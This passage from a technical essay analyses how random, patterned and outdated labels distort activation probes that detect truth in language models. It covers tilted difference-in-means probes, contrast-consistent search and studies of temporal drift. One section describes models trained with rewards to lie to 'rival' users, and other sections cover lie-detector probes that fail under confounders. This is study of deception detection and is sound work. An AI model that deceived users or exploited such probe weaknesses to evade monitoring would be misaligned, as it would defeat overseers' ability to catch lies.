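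Stability selection removes some of this noise, because an accidental correlation may not appear in every resample. But all the resamples come from the same dataset, so a correlation created by its wrong labels can recur in many refits.

Filtering can make matters worse for these probes. *H-Neurons* kept only questions that the model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. Suppose that, judged by the real answers, a model is consistently right on 60% of questions and consistently wrong on 20%, and that 10% of the stored answers are wrong. If the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the dataset, the questions fall into these groups:

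| Model's real performance | Stored answer | Share of all questions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | right | 54% | correct |
| Always right | wrong | 6% | hallucination |
| Always wrong | right or wrong | 20% | hallucination |

With 10% of the stored answers wrong, 6 of every 26 answers labeled "hallucinations" (23%) are actually correct, while the "correct" group contains no errors. Checking that the model answers consistently doesn't remove these errors, because a model that always gives the right answer will fail to match a wrong stored answer every time. The errors shrink the probe's signal by 23%.

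An experiment could test these predictions by swapping a known share of answers, selecting neurons again and measuring the new ones on clean data. It should compare how well the old and new neurons detect or affect true answers, as well as how many appear on both lists. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that different attribution methods could produce the same refusal behaviour in a model through largely separate sets of neurons. A changed list therefore doesn't prove that label errors made the selection worse.

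## Label errors that follow a pattern

Unlike random label errors, errors that follow a pattern change the direction of the difference in means. Suppose annotators sometimes mark a false claim as true because they have heard it many times, and a true claim as false because it sounds odd. The probe then partly learns to detect familiarity, and more labels from the same annotators only make it learn this more precisely.

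### A 14-degree tilt

Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $f$ be 1 for a statement that sounds familiar and −1 for one that doesn't. The two features are independent, all four combinations are equally common, and a statement's activation is simply $(t, f)$. Annotators label a statement correctly whenever truth and familiarity agree. When the two disagree, a share $q$ of the labels follows familiarity instead of truth. For $q = 0.2$, this gives:

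| Statement | Activation | Share of all statements | Share labelled true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, familiar | $(1, 1)$ | 25% | 100% |
| True, unfamiliar | $(1, -1)$ | 25% | 80% |
| False, familiar | $(-1, 1)$ | 25% | 20% |
| False, unfamiliar | $(-1, -1)$ | 25% | 0% |

The statements labelled true make up half of the total, and their mean activation is

$$\left(\frac{25 + 20 - 5}{50},\ \frac{25 - 20 + 5}{50}\right) = (0.8,\ 0.2).$$

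The mean of those labelled false is the mirror image, $(-0.8, -0.2)$. In general,

$$\theta_{\text{DM}} = 2\,(1-q,\ q).$$

A probe that detected only truth would point along $(1, 0)$. This one is off by $\arctan(0.2/0.8)$, or 14 degrees, although only 10% of all labels are wrong. If the same number of errors were random, the difference in means would be $(1.6, 0)$, which is slightly shorter but points in the correct direction.

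Without noise, the tilted probe still classifies every statement correctly until $q$ reaches one half. The results in the next table include random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate and assume unlimited training data.

| $q$ | Wrong labels | Tilt | Accuracy where truth and familiarity agree | Accuracy where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
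| 0.1 | 5% | 6° | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 14° | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 23° | 99.6% | 85.3% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 34° | 99.7% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 45° | 99.8% | 50.0% |

The probe gets worse only on familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths, the claims we would most want a detector for. It improves on other statements because it now uses both truth and familiarity, which agree in those cases. A test set with few familiar falsehoods or unfamiliar truths could therefore make the faulty probe look better than a correct one.

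The tilt also depends on how strongly the model represents each feature. If familiarity moves the activations three times as far as truth does, they become $(t, 3f)$, and the difference in means for $q = 0.2$ is proportional to $(0.8, 0.6)$. The probe's score is then $0.8t + 1.8f$, so it misclassifies every familiar falsehood and every unfamiliar truth. Its accuracy is 50%, even without noise and with only 10% of the labels wrong. LDA corrects for the extra variance and brings the score back to $0.8t + 0.2f$. The remaining $0.2f$ comes from the label errors, which LDA can't correct.

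### Rare disagreements

In most datasets, truth and familiarity probably disagree on far fewer than half of the statements. Let $u$ be the share on which they disagree, with the share $q$ of those labelled by familiarity as before. Then

$$\theta_{\text{DM}} \propto \big(1 - 2uq,\ \ 1 - 2u(1-q)\big).$$

The first number is the share of labels that match truth minus the share that don't. The second is the same difference for familiarity.

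Least-squares regression on the labels gives the same direction as LDA. With labels of 1 and −1, the average label is 1 for familiar truths and $1 - 2q$ for unfamiliar ones. The two weights $a$ and $b$ must therefore satisfy $a + b = 1$ and $a - b = 1 - 2q$. The solution is $(1-q, q)$ for any $u$.

| Statements that disagree ($u$) | Of these, mislabelled ($q$) | Wrong labels overall | Tilt, difference in means | Tilt, LDA |
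|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0° | 0° |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 14° | 14° |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 39° | 0° |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 41° | 14° |
| 0% | – | 0% | 45° | undetermined |

The difference in means tilts whenever truth and familiarity are correlated in the training data, even if every label is correct. LDA avoids this tilt as long as the data include some correctly labelled examples where the two differ. But if a fifth of such examples are mislabelled, LDA tilts by 14 degrees, even when they make up only 2% of the dataset. LDA also corrects the tilt less completely in practice. With the same noise as before, its tilt in the third row would be 18 degrees instead of zero.

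An overall error rate can therefore be misleading. In the fourth row, if we rechecked 200 random labels, we would find about four errors and might reasonably decide that the dataset is clean. If we rechecked 200 statements on which truth and familiarity disagree, we would find about 40. However, we have to suspect the pattern before we can choose those statements.

Automatic searches for wrong labels may also overlook these errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) presents a method that looks for training examples lacking the features shared by the rest of their labelled class. On the noisiest human labels in a set of small photographs, the method separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, while older measures such as the training loss fell to between 0.73 and 0.76. Most of the errors it missed were between classes that are easy to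 confuse. A familiar falsehood labelled "true" is a similar case, since it shares a feature with most other statements labelled "true".

A direct comparison of how random and patterned label errors affect activation probes would be useful. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides a suitable benchmark, TRIVIA+, which has four sets of faulty training labels alongside the clean ones. One set comes from an AI judge that is right 74.9% of the time. Another uses all of one annotator's labels that differ from the final ones, to imitate a badly trained annotator. A third inserts disagreeing labels at random, and the last flips labels at random. Matching the sets for error rate and training the same probe on each would show how much the pattern matters.

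### What is true and what sounds true

The example assumes that language models can distinguish whether a claim sounds true from whether it is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the two a model follows when its examples fit both.

Researchers gave the model a list of obvious claims, each marked true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). They then asked it to judge a claim for which first impressions mislead. One test set has 287 surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", and the other has 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles". A model that has learned from the examples to judge whether a claim sounds true will do badly on both.

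Wen and colleagues ran this test on checkpoints saved throughout the pre-training of OLMo3, a family of open models. The models switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility across checkpoints, rather than steadily improving, while their results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints did not remove such switches in a related arithmetic test.

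This was a prompting test, which compared the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False", so it doesn't show what a probe would have found in the activations. But many probe training sets resemble the list of obvious claims. Their false statements, such as one that puts Paris in Germany, also sound false, so $u$ is close to zero. This is close to perfect aliasing, where the labels fit both truth and plausibility. Running existing probes on these 564 claims would be a simple way to find out which of the two the probes learned to detect.

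### When two labels always coincide

Jayabahu studied the case where $u$ is exactly zero, using a game instead of factual statements. The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe cannot succeed by predicting a particular letter.

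In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. He then fitted two logistic probes to predict the secret bit from activations at the last position of the prompt, one using only ally trials and the other using both ally and rival trials. The table gives the AUROC of both probes on new rival trials at the model's final layer.

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
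|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, always gives rivals the same answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, always gives rivals the same answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The second probe recovers the bit perfectly from the same activations, so the model had not learned to hide the truth, even though an AUROC of 0.006 could suggest that it had.

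The explanation starts with the labels. On ally trials, the secret bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always equal. Fitting a probe to one is therefore the same calculation as fitting it to the other, and gives the same weights. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit. Exchanging the two labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one, so

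$$\text{AUROC for the prescribed answer} = 1 - \text{AUROC for the truth}.$$

The Gemma probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This relation follows from the labels alone, but it doesn't determine which of the two AUROCs will be high, as the last two rows of the table show.

The two-feature example suggests that a probe may follow whichever feature is more strongly represented. With $u = 0$, the difference in means points equally along both features, so the stronger one determines the ranking when they disagree. In the models whose final-layer probes ranked the truth in reverse, ally-fitted probes at earlier layers still reached an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth. This would make sense if the prescribed answer becomes more prominent as the model gets closer to producing it. However, Jayabahu points out that identical labels don't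 imply that the model has two separate directions, so this is only a possible explanation.

Jayabahu also cautions that the improvement may not come entirely from separating the labels, because the mixed probe had about twice as much training data (700 trials compared with roughly 350) and he did not run a comparison with equal amounts. More importantly, he notes that the mixed probe needs deceptive examples with correct labels, which we may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

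Finally, the prompt states the bit, so the probe might be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived reliably in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

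### Truth or following instructions?

The same problem affects lie detectors built for more general use. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight earlier probes, plus an adapted version of one of them, on Llama-3.3-70B. In one test, the model gets a question such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Seven of the nine probes had an AUROC below 0.2, meaning they ranked the wrong answer as more truthful in over 80% of comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer. An eighth scored 0.39. The ninth scored 0.96, but when tested on ordinary honest and false answers, it mostly ranked the false ones as more truthful.

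Language models are usually following their instructions when they make true statements, so the probes' training data contained few examples that separated compliance from truth.

The paper's own probe is trained on statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, and on yes–no questions for which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. The training data includes both answers to each question, each labelled by whether it is factually correct. These questions add correctly labelled disagreements, as defined above. The new probe scored 1.000 on the test with brackets, as expected, because that test closely resembles its training data.

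A separate role-play test is more informative. The researchers told the model to play a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, then inserted either a factual answer or the character's false one. Both answers followed the same system prompt, so the label couldn't be inferred from the prompt. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier probe and 0.328 for one based on asking the model whether it has just lied.

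That last probe shows that passing tests for known confounders isn't enough. On Gemma 4 31B, it was nearly perfect on all three of the paper's confounder tests, including the one for compliance, but scored only 0.171 on the role-play. Some other feature must have caused the failure. We can add training examples that separate truth from the confounders we know about, but a probe may still rely on one we haven't thought of.

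### Models that make systematic errors

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) compared correct and patterned labels more directly in an older paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 quirky models, one for each pairing of eight base models and 12 datasets, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is "Bob".

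Bob's errors come from rules that a careless person might use. He judges whether a review is positive by checking for any word from a list of positive words. He judges whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never". These rules often give the right label, so his labels have the kind of pattern described above.

In their main experiments, Mallen and colleagues gave the probes correct labels. They fitted each probe to activations from Alice's prompts, where the model's answers also tend to be correct, and tested it on Bob's prompts. They measured how much of the gap between a weak and a strong reference probe it closed:

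$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{weak}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{strong}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{weak}}}.$$

The best method, logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between references of 0.53 and 0.87. A probe trained with correct labels can therefore often find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. These experiments used wrong labels to train the language model, not the probe, so the 89% and 75% figures don't measure the probe's resistance to label errors.

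Mallen and colleagues fitted the weak reference probe to final-layer activations from Bob's prompts, using Bob's labels. Its AUROC for the truth on hard questions averaged 0.53, hardly better than guessing. A probe fitted to the same kind of activations with correct labels reached 0.86. The activations contained information about the truth in both cases, but the patterned errors in Bob's labels led to a probe that barely tracked it. The effect is probably larger at the final layer, where the model is about to give Bob's answer.

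In a further test, they trained probes with Bob's labels on his prompts and applied them to Alice's. The model answered Alice's prompts correctly, but the probes' predictions did not follow its output. The probes seem to have learned Bob's rule and applied it to Alice's prompts as well.

In the main experiments, too, the correct answer and the model's output nearly always coincide on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to follow either one. Jayabahu later studied this ambiguity. On Bob's prompts, middle-layer probes mostly followed the correct answer, while later-layer probes sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer at which a probe gets at least 95% of the way from chance to its best score on familiar data. This rule needs no deceptive examples, but it relies on the correct answer appearing at an earlier layer than the model's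 output.

### Doing without labels

One way to keep probes from learning patterns in human labels is to train them without those labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the model's activations that fits a basic property of truth, that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

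For each yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS creates one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". It records the activations for both, then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation and does the same for "No". Otherwise, the easiest direction to find would be the one that separates the two words. A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

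$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,\, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain predictions, since the probe could otherwise output 0.5 every time. If $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The final prediction averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives 0.85 in the first case.

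The CCS loss stays the same if the probe swaps the two texts' probabilities for every question, so training does not determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the orientation that gave the higher accuracy on the test set. This uses only one bit from the labels, but it can make a weak method look better than it is. Mallen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that even some probes with random weights score well after this step.

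Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers, after correcting for bias toward certain answers, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on correct labels. CCS also remained accurate when the prompt contained wrong answers to earlier questions. For UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, these wrong answers lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

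### Any feature can be consistent

CCS assumes that few features other than truth would satisfy its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this is not so. Take any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and let

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h.$$

The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero. The rule that determines the probabilities could be whether the question mentions an animal, or whether "Yes" sounds like the familiar answer. In the second case, CCS would have the same problem as a probe trained on the faulty labels.

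The proof shows that such probes would have a perfect loss, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly with DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They used film reviews, which CCS and two other unsupervised methods could classify as positive or negative. When they added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, all three methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. The two simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word instead. The CCS probes varied with their random starting weights, but many also sorted by the added word, some with 100% accuracy.

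A more realistic version of the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may instead detect only whether Alice's word matches the answer at the end of the prompt. Either way, the probe no longer detects what the researchers wanted.

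Alice's opinion doesn't have to appear in the prompt. In another experiment, earlier examples showed that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then answered wrongly about companies but correctly about other topics. The simpler methods were much less affected.

Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments. The added words and opinions were independent of the right answer, so many examples had one feature without the other, which let the method separate them. In the two-feature example, the probe tilts by only 14 degrees when a fifth of the labels are wrong on examples where the features disagree. A method that follows the strongest feature would be off by 90 degrees if that feature were familiarity. Labels with moderate patterned errors may therefore be better than no labels.

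*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a way to keep CCS from picking up distracting features instead of truth. It groups similar activation pairs, then subtracts each group's mean from the pairs in it. If the groups correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the difference between them. The method depends on the distracting feature forming clear groups, which seems less likely for something gradual like familiarity.

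Unsupervised methods can in principle use all the available questions, including those too hard for people to label, but Mallen and colleagues also found that CCS did worse this way. When they fitted it to all the questions instead of Alice's easy ones, the share of the gap it recovered fell from 54% to 15%.

### Newer methods without labels

More recent work lets the language model generate its own labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation. It looks for a set of labels $D$ with a high value of

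$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. $I(D)$ counts logical conflicts, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, fixes any conflicts, and usually keeps the change if $U$ goes up. Early on, it sometimes accepts a set with a lower $U$ to avoid getting stuck.

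The researchers then trained language models on these labels. On TruthfulQA, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did as well as it did with the correct labels, but an 8-billion-parameter one did somewhat worse. The method also beat human labels on two tasks where human labels were unreliable. In one, which was to judge which of two blog posts a man had written, human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the method reached 80%, the same as training on the correct answers.

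These results are for models trained on the labels, not for activation probes, but the same labels could train a probe. The method still depends on the model already associating the right concept with the task. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing. This test is artificial, since nothing in the task description mentions the sun, and it doesn't show what happens when the model represents the truth but another concept fits the questions more naturally.

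Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared CCS, other unsupervised probes and a variant of coherence maximisation that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. They also included a probe trained with correct labels on an easy task, judging statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

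In one experiment, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem from two options. Canavan and colleagues randomly chose one of the solutions and added a feature unrelated to correctness. When the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The size of the loss seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model, as the two-feature example suggests.

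Results were worse on political statements. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, nearly all the methods, including the probe trained on easy labels, matched the political labels more closely than the correctness labels. The exceptions were methods that combine many unsupervised probes, but these were unreliable in the other tests.

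The probe with easy labels did better at finding malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. It doesn't use those examples, so their imbalance can't affect it. On Llama 3.1 70B it had an AUROC of 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75, but on the 8B model it reached only 0.67. Combining CCS with the easy labels sometimes helped, but it did not solve the problem of a feature more prominent than truth. Solving that still requires some correctly labelled examples in which the feature and the truth differ.

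## Labels that have gone out of date

The statement "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" was true until January 2023, when Josh Shapiro took office. A "true" label from 2021 is now outdated. An outdated label's effect on a probe depends on when the annotator wrote the label, when the model's training data ends (its cutoff), and when we ask the question.

### One governor, three dates

Suppose we ask in 2024, when the statement is false, and the model represents whoever was governor at its cutoff as the current one.

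| Label written | Model's cutoff | Label | Model | World in 2024 | Effect on training | Effect on scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | true | true | false | Fits the probe to the model's outdated view | Rewards a wrong "true" |
| 2021 | 2024 | true | false | false | Pushes the probe away from both the model and the world | Penalises a correct "false" |
| 2024 | 2022 | false | true | false | Pushes the probe away from what the model represents | Penalises a probe that reads the model correctly |
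| 2024 | 2024 | false | false | false | None | None |

In the first row, the label and the model are out of date in the same way. The activation should look like that of any other true statement, so the label does no harm if we only want to read what the model represents. In the third row, the label is correct but can still distort a probe used for that purpose. When a model is out of date, we have to choose between labels as of the question date, which suit a detector of current falsehoods, and labels as of the model's cutoff, which suit a detector of what the model represents. Updating old labels can therefore make the second kind of detector worse.

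To estimate how many labels have expired, suppose a position changes hands at an average rate of $\rho$ times a year. After $T$ years, the share of labels naming a former holder is about

$$1 - e^{-\rho T}.$$

If an office changes hands once every four years on average, a label naming its holder has a 53% chance of being wrong after three years. In a dataset of 1,000 statements, half of them labelled true, where 100 of the true ones name office holders, about 53 labels would then be wrong. That is 5.3% of the dataset, but more than half of the "true" labels about office holders. The "false" labels mostly stay correct, because a randomly chosen wrong name rarely takes office later. If the model is up to date, these errors can tilt the truth direction as other patterned errors do.

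### Telling an outdated answer from an invented one

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations contain signs that a fact has changed since the model's cutoff. They built 3,511 queries about 1,342 facts from dated histories of heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners in Wikidata, a public database. Each query is about a year from 2010 to 2026 in which the holder did not change. A fact has "drifted" if the holder at the model's cutoff differs from the holder in April 2026.

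The paper defines five states for the model's answers. Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, and C has coached it since. We ask the model who coaches it in 2026.

| State | Model's cutoff | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | 2024 | C |
| Anachronism | 2024 | A or B |
| Stale recall | 2022 | A |
| Obsolete-current | 2022 | B |
| Confabulation | 2022 | Somebody with no record of coaching the team |

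Stale recall covers only answers that were already out of date at the model's training cutoff. When Llama-2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Wolf as governor in 2024, its answer was obsolete-current, because Wolf was still governor at the cutoff.

Elbadry and colleagues trained two L1-penalized linear probes on the residual stream at the start of the model's answer. The first predicts whether the fact has drifted. The second applies only to drifted facts and separates stale recall from confabulation. They tested both probes on unseen facts and used only query years after the cutoff year, because otherwise the year in the question would reveal much of the drift label.

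| Model | Cutoff | Drift, AUROC | Stale or invented, AUROC | Stale answers | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Sep 2022 | 0.914 | 0.965 ± 0.027 | 190 | 864 |
| Mistral-7B | Sep 2023 | 0.925 | 0.990 ± 0.015 | 58 | 395 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dec 2023 | 0.923 | 0.987 ± 0.017 | 76 | 332 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jun 2024 | 0.827 | 0.889 ± 0.111 | 18 | 226 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Jun 2024 | 0.801 | 0.939 ± 0.070 | 71 | 135 |
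| Gemma-2-2B | Jun 2024 | 0.828 | 0.995 ± 0.009 | 41 | 187 |

The second probe does very well, but on few examples. Qwen gave 18 stale answers in total, so a test set with a fifth of the facts would contain about four. The probe's data also included no obsolete-current answers like "Wolf", the simplest kind of outdated answer. An answer counted as "invented" if it matched nobody in the database, which could be incomplete. Models may also recall former coaches of famous clubs and invent names for obscure ones, in which case a probe that detects fame would also separate stale answers from invented ones.

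The transfer tests cover only the drift probe. The table gives average AUROC before and after each change.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of position absent from training (18 kinds, leaving out one at a time) | 0.882 | 0.821 |
| Four new ways of wording the question | 0.914 | 0.905 |
| No words about time in the prompt | 0.919 | 0.881 |
| Training labels that allow for a cutoff uncertain by 12 months either way | 0.882 | 0.840 |

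Elbadry and colleagues also gave two models the same questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The drift probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. They argue that the signal must be specific to the model, because the prompts were identical. But they had trained each probe on labels based on its own model's cutoff. Two text-only classifiers trained on those two sets of labels could show the same pattern.

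A model can't contain news from after its training data ends, so the drift probe is probably detecting signs that a change was likely. One such sign is how often the position changed hands before. Elbadry and colleagues tested the formula $1 - e^{-\rho T}$ as a detector, with the rate $\rho$ taken from each position's history and the time $T$ counted from the cutoff. On the 92% of queries where the position had changed hands before the cutoff, the formula reached an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe reached 0.91. The probe must therefore be using more than the rate of past changes.

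Truthfulness probes detected drift little better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.55 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and 0.53 for CCS. This is partly because the models were often wrong even about facts that hadn't changed. Across all query years, Llama-2 answered only about 14% of the queries on unchanged facts correctly, and nearly all of its answers on changed facts were wrong. At those rates, even a perfect detector of wrong answers would have an AUROC of only about 0.57 for detecting drift.

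### When a model has stored both answers

A later cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model will give the newer answer. Its training data may mention Wolf far more often than Shapiro, and it may have learned both names. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this a parametric temporal conflict. For a question $q$, a date cue $c$ such as "As of 2024", an old answer and a new one, it requires

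$$P(\text{old} \mid q) > P(\text{new} \mid q), \qquad P(\text{new} \mid q, c) \gg P(\text{old} \mid q, c).$$

In practice they compare average log-probabilities per token, and any lead for the new answer counts in the second condition.

They built 8,746 records of one office holder replacing another between 2010 and 2024. To exclude facts that a model never learned, they kept a record only if the new answer's average log-probability per token was at least −3 with the date cue, which is a geometric mean probability of about 5% per token. This filter is fairly loose. A three-token name with token probabilities of 1%, 50% and 50% has a geometric mean of 14% and passes, although the model would produce it only about once in 400 attempts. Some of the "conflicts" may therefore be guesses between two plausible names.

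| Model | Records kept | Conflicts among these | New answer wins after a date prefix | After replacing one activation | After adding the conflict direction / a random one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61.4% | 72.3% | 51.5% / 25.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78.2% | 85.1% | 61.7% / 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 29.3% / 24.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 38.2% / 31.2% |

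The date-prefix column is partly circular, because Hossain and colleagues selected conflicts in which the new answer wins when the question begins "As of [year], who was…". With the prefix "In [year]:", the new answer wins in 61% to 81% of these conflicts, so a small change in how the date is stated brings back the old answer in the other 19% to 39%.

For the next column, they used the same replacement method as Marks and Tegmark, copying the last prompt token's vector from a run with the date cue into one without it. The best layers were all in the upper part of the network, but this is less informative than it looks because at the last layer that vector completely determines the first token of the answer. It is more interesting that the effect gets close to its peak by layer 18 of 32 in Mistral, and by layer 22 or 23 in the other models.

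The last column tests a direction, the average change in activation that the date cue causes. Adding this direction to the activation worked much better than adding a random vector of the same length in the two Qwen models, but only slightly better in Mistral and Llama.

A linear probe could hardly predict which questions would cause a conflict, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66 on subjects absent from its training data. This is compatible with the drift probe's success because the two probes have different inputs and targets. The drift probe uses activations from the start of a chat model's answer to detect facts that changed after the cutoff, whereas this one uses activations from the end of the question in a base model to detect competition between two stored answers. We also can't compile one list of conflicting facts for all models, because only six of the 1,287 records that caused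 a conflict in at least one of the four models did so in every model.

These experiments compared answers, so they don't show how a truth probe would score "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" in a model with such a conflict.

### What a date does to the activations

A date in the prompt can affect a probe only if attention carries it to the token that the probe reads. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) identifies attention heads that matter for recalling dated facts but not timeless ones. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 15 and another in layer 18 attend strongly to phrases such as "In 1999" and to the subject that follows. Setting these heads to zero lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 29.7% to 25.6% for dated facts, but only from 61.8% to 61.7% for timeless ones. The heads also respond, less strongly, to indirect dates such as "In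 the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". The model kept most of its ability to recall dated facts without them, so other parts must carry the date too.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, followed the date through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and blocked attention to the year from different positions. The year reaches the answer by two routes:

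- In the early and middle layers, the subject's tokens read the year. The vector at the last of them then favours the answer that was right in that year, and the final position reads this vector.
- From the middle layers on, the final position reads the year directly, and feed-forward layers turn it into a preference for one answer.

When only these two routes were open, the year had 69% to 90% of its full effect on the answer. The subject route contributed 64% to 75% of the two routes' combined effect for political offices, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

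This suggests putting the date first. If the sentence is "In 2021, Tom Wolf was the governor of Pennsylvania", the year can change the vectors for Wolf's name as well as the one at the full stop. If "in 2021" comes at the end, it can still change the vector at the full stop but not those for the name, because a token can't attend to later ones. Niwa and colleagues tested only prompts with the year first and measured the next word, so the effect of word order on a truth probe is still a prediction.

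When a statement has no date, "is" has to refer to some present time. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used verb tenses to estimate which year models treat as the present. They gave models the words "In [year] there" and looked for the first year in which "is", "are" and "will" were together more probable than "was" and "were". Across 13 base models, this year was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average.

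Telling the model the date barely changes this. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small OLMo model to use a system prompt that states the current year, then tested it with 351 years. The model named the right year 94.6% of the time when asked, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. In the best of the other models they tested, the tenses matched 53.3% of the time. So even with a general note that it is now 2026, a model may still treat a present-tense statement as referring to the time of its training cutoff.

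### Dating statements and re-checking labels

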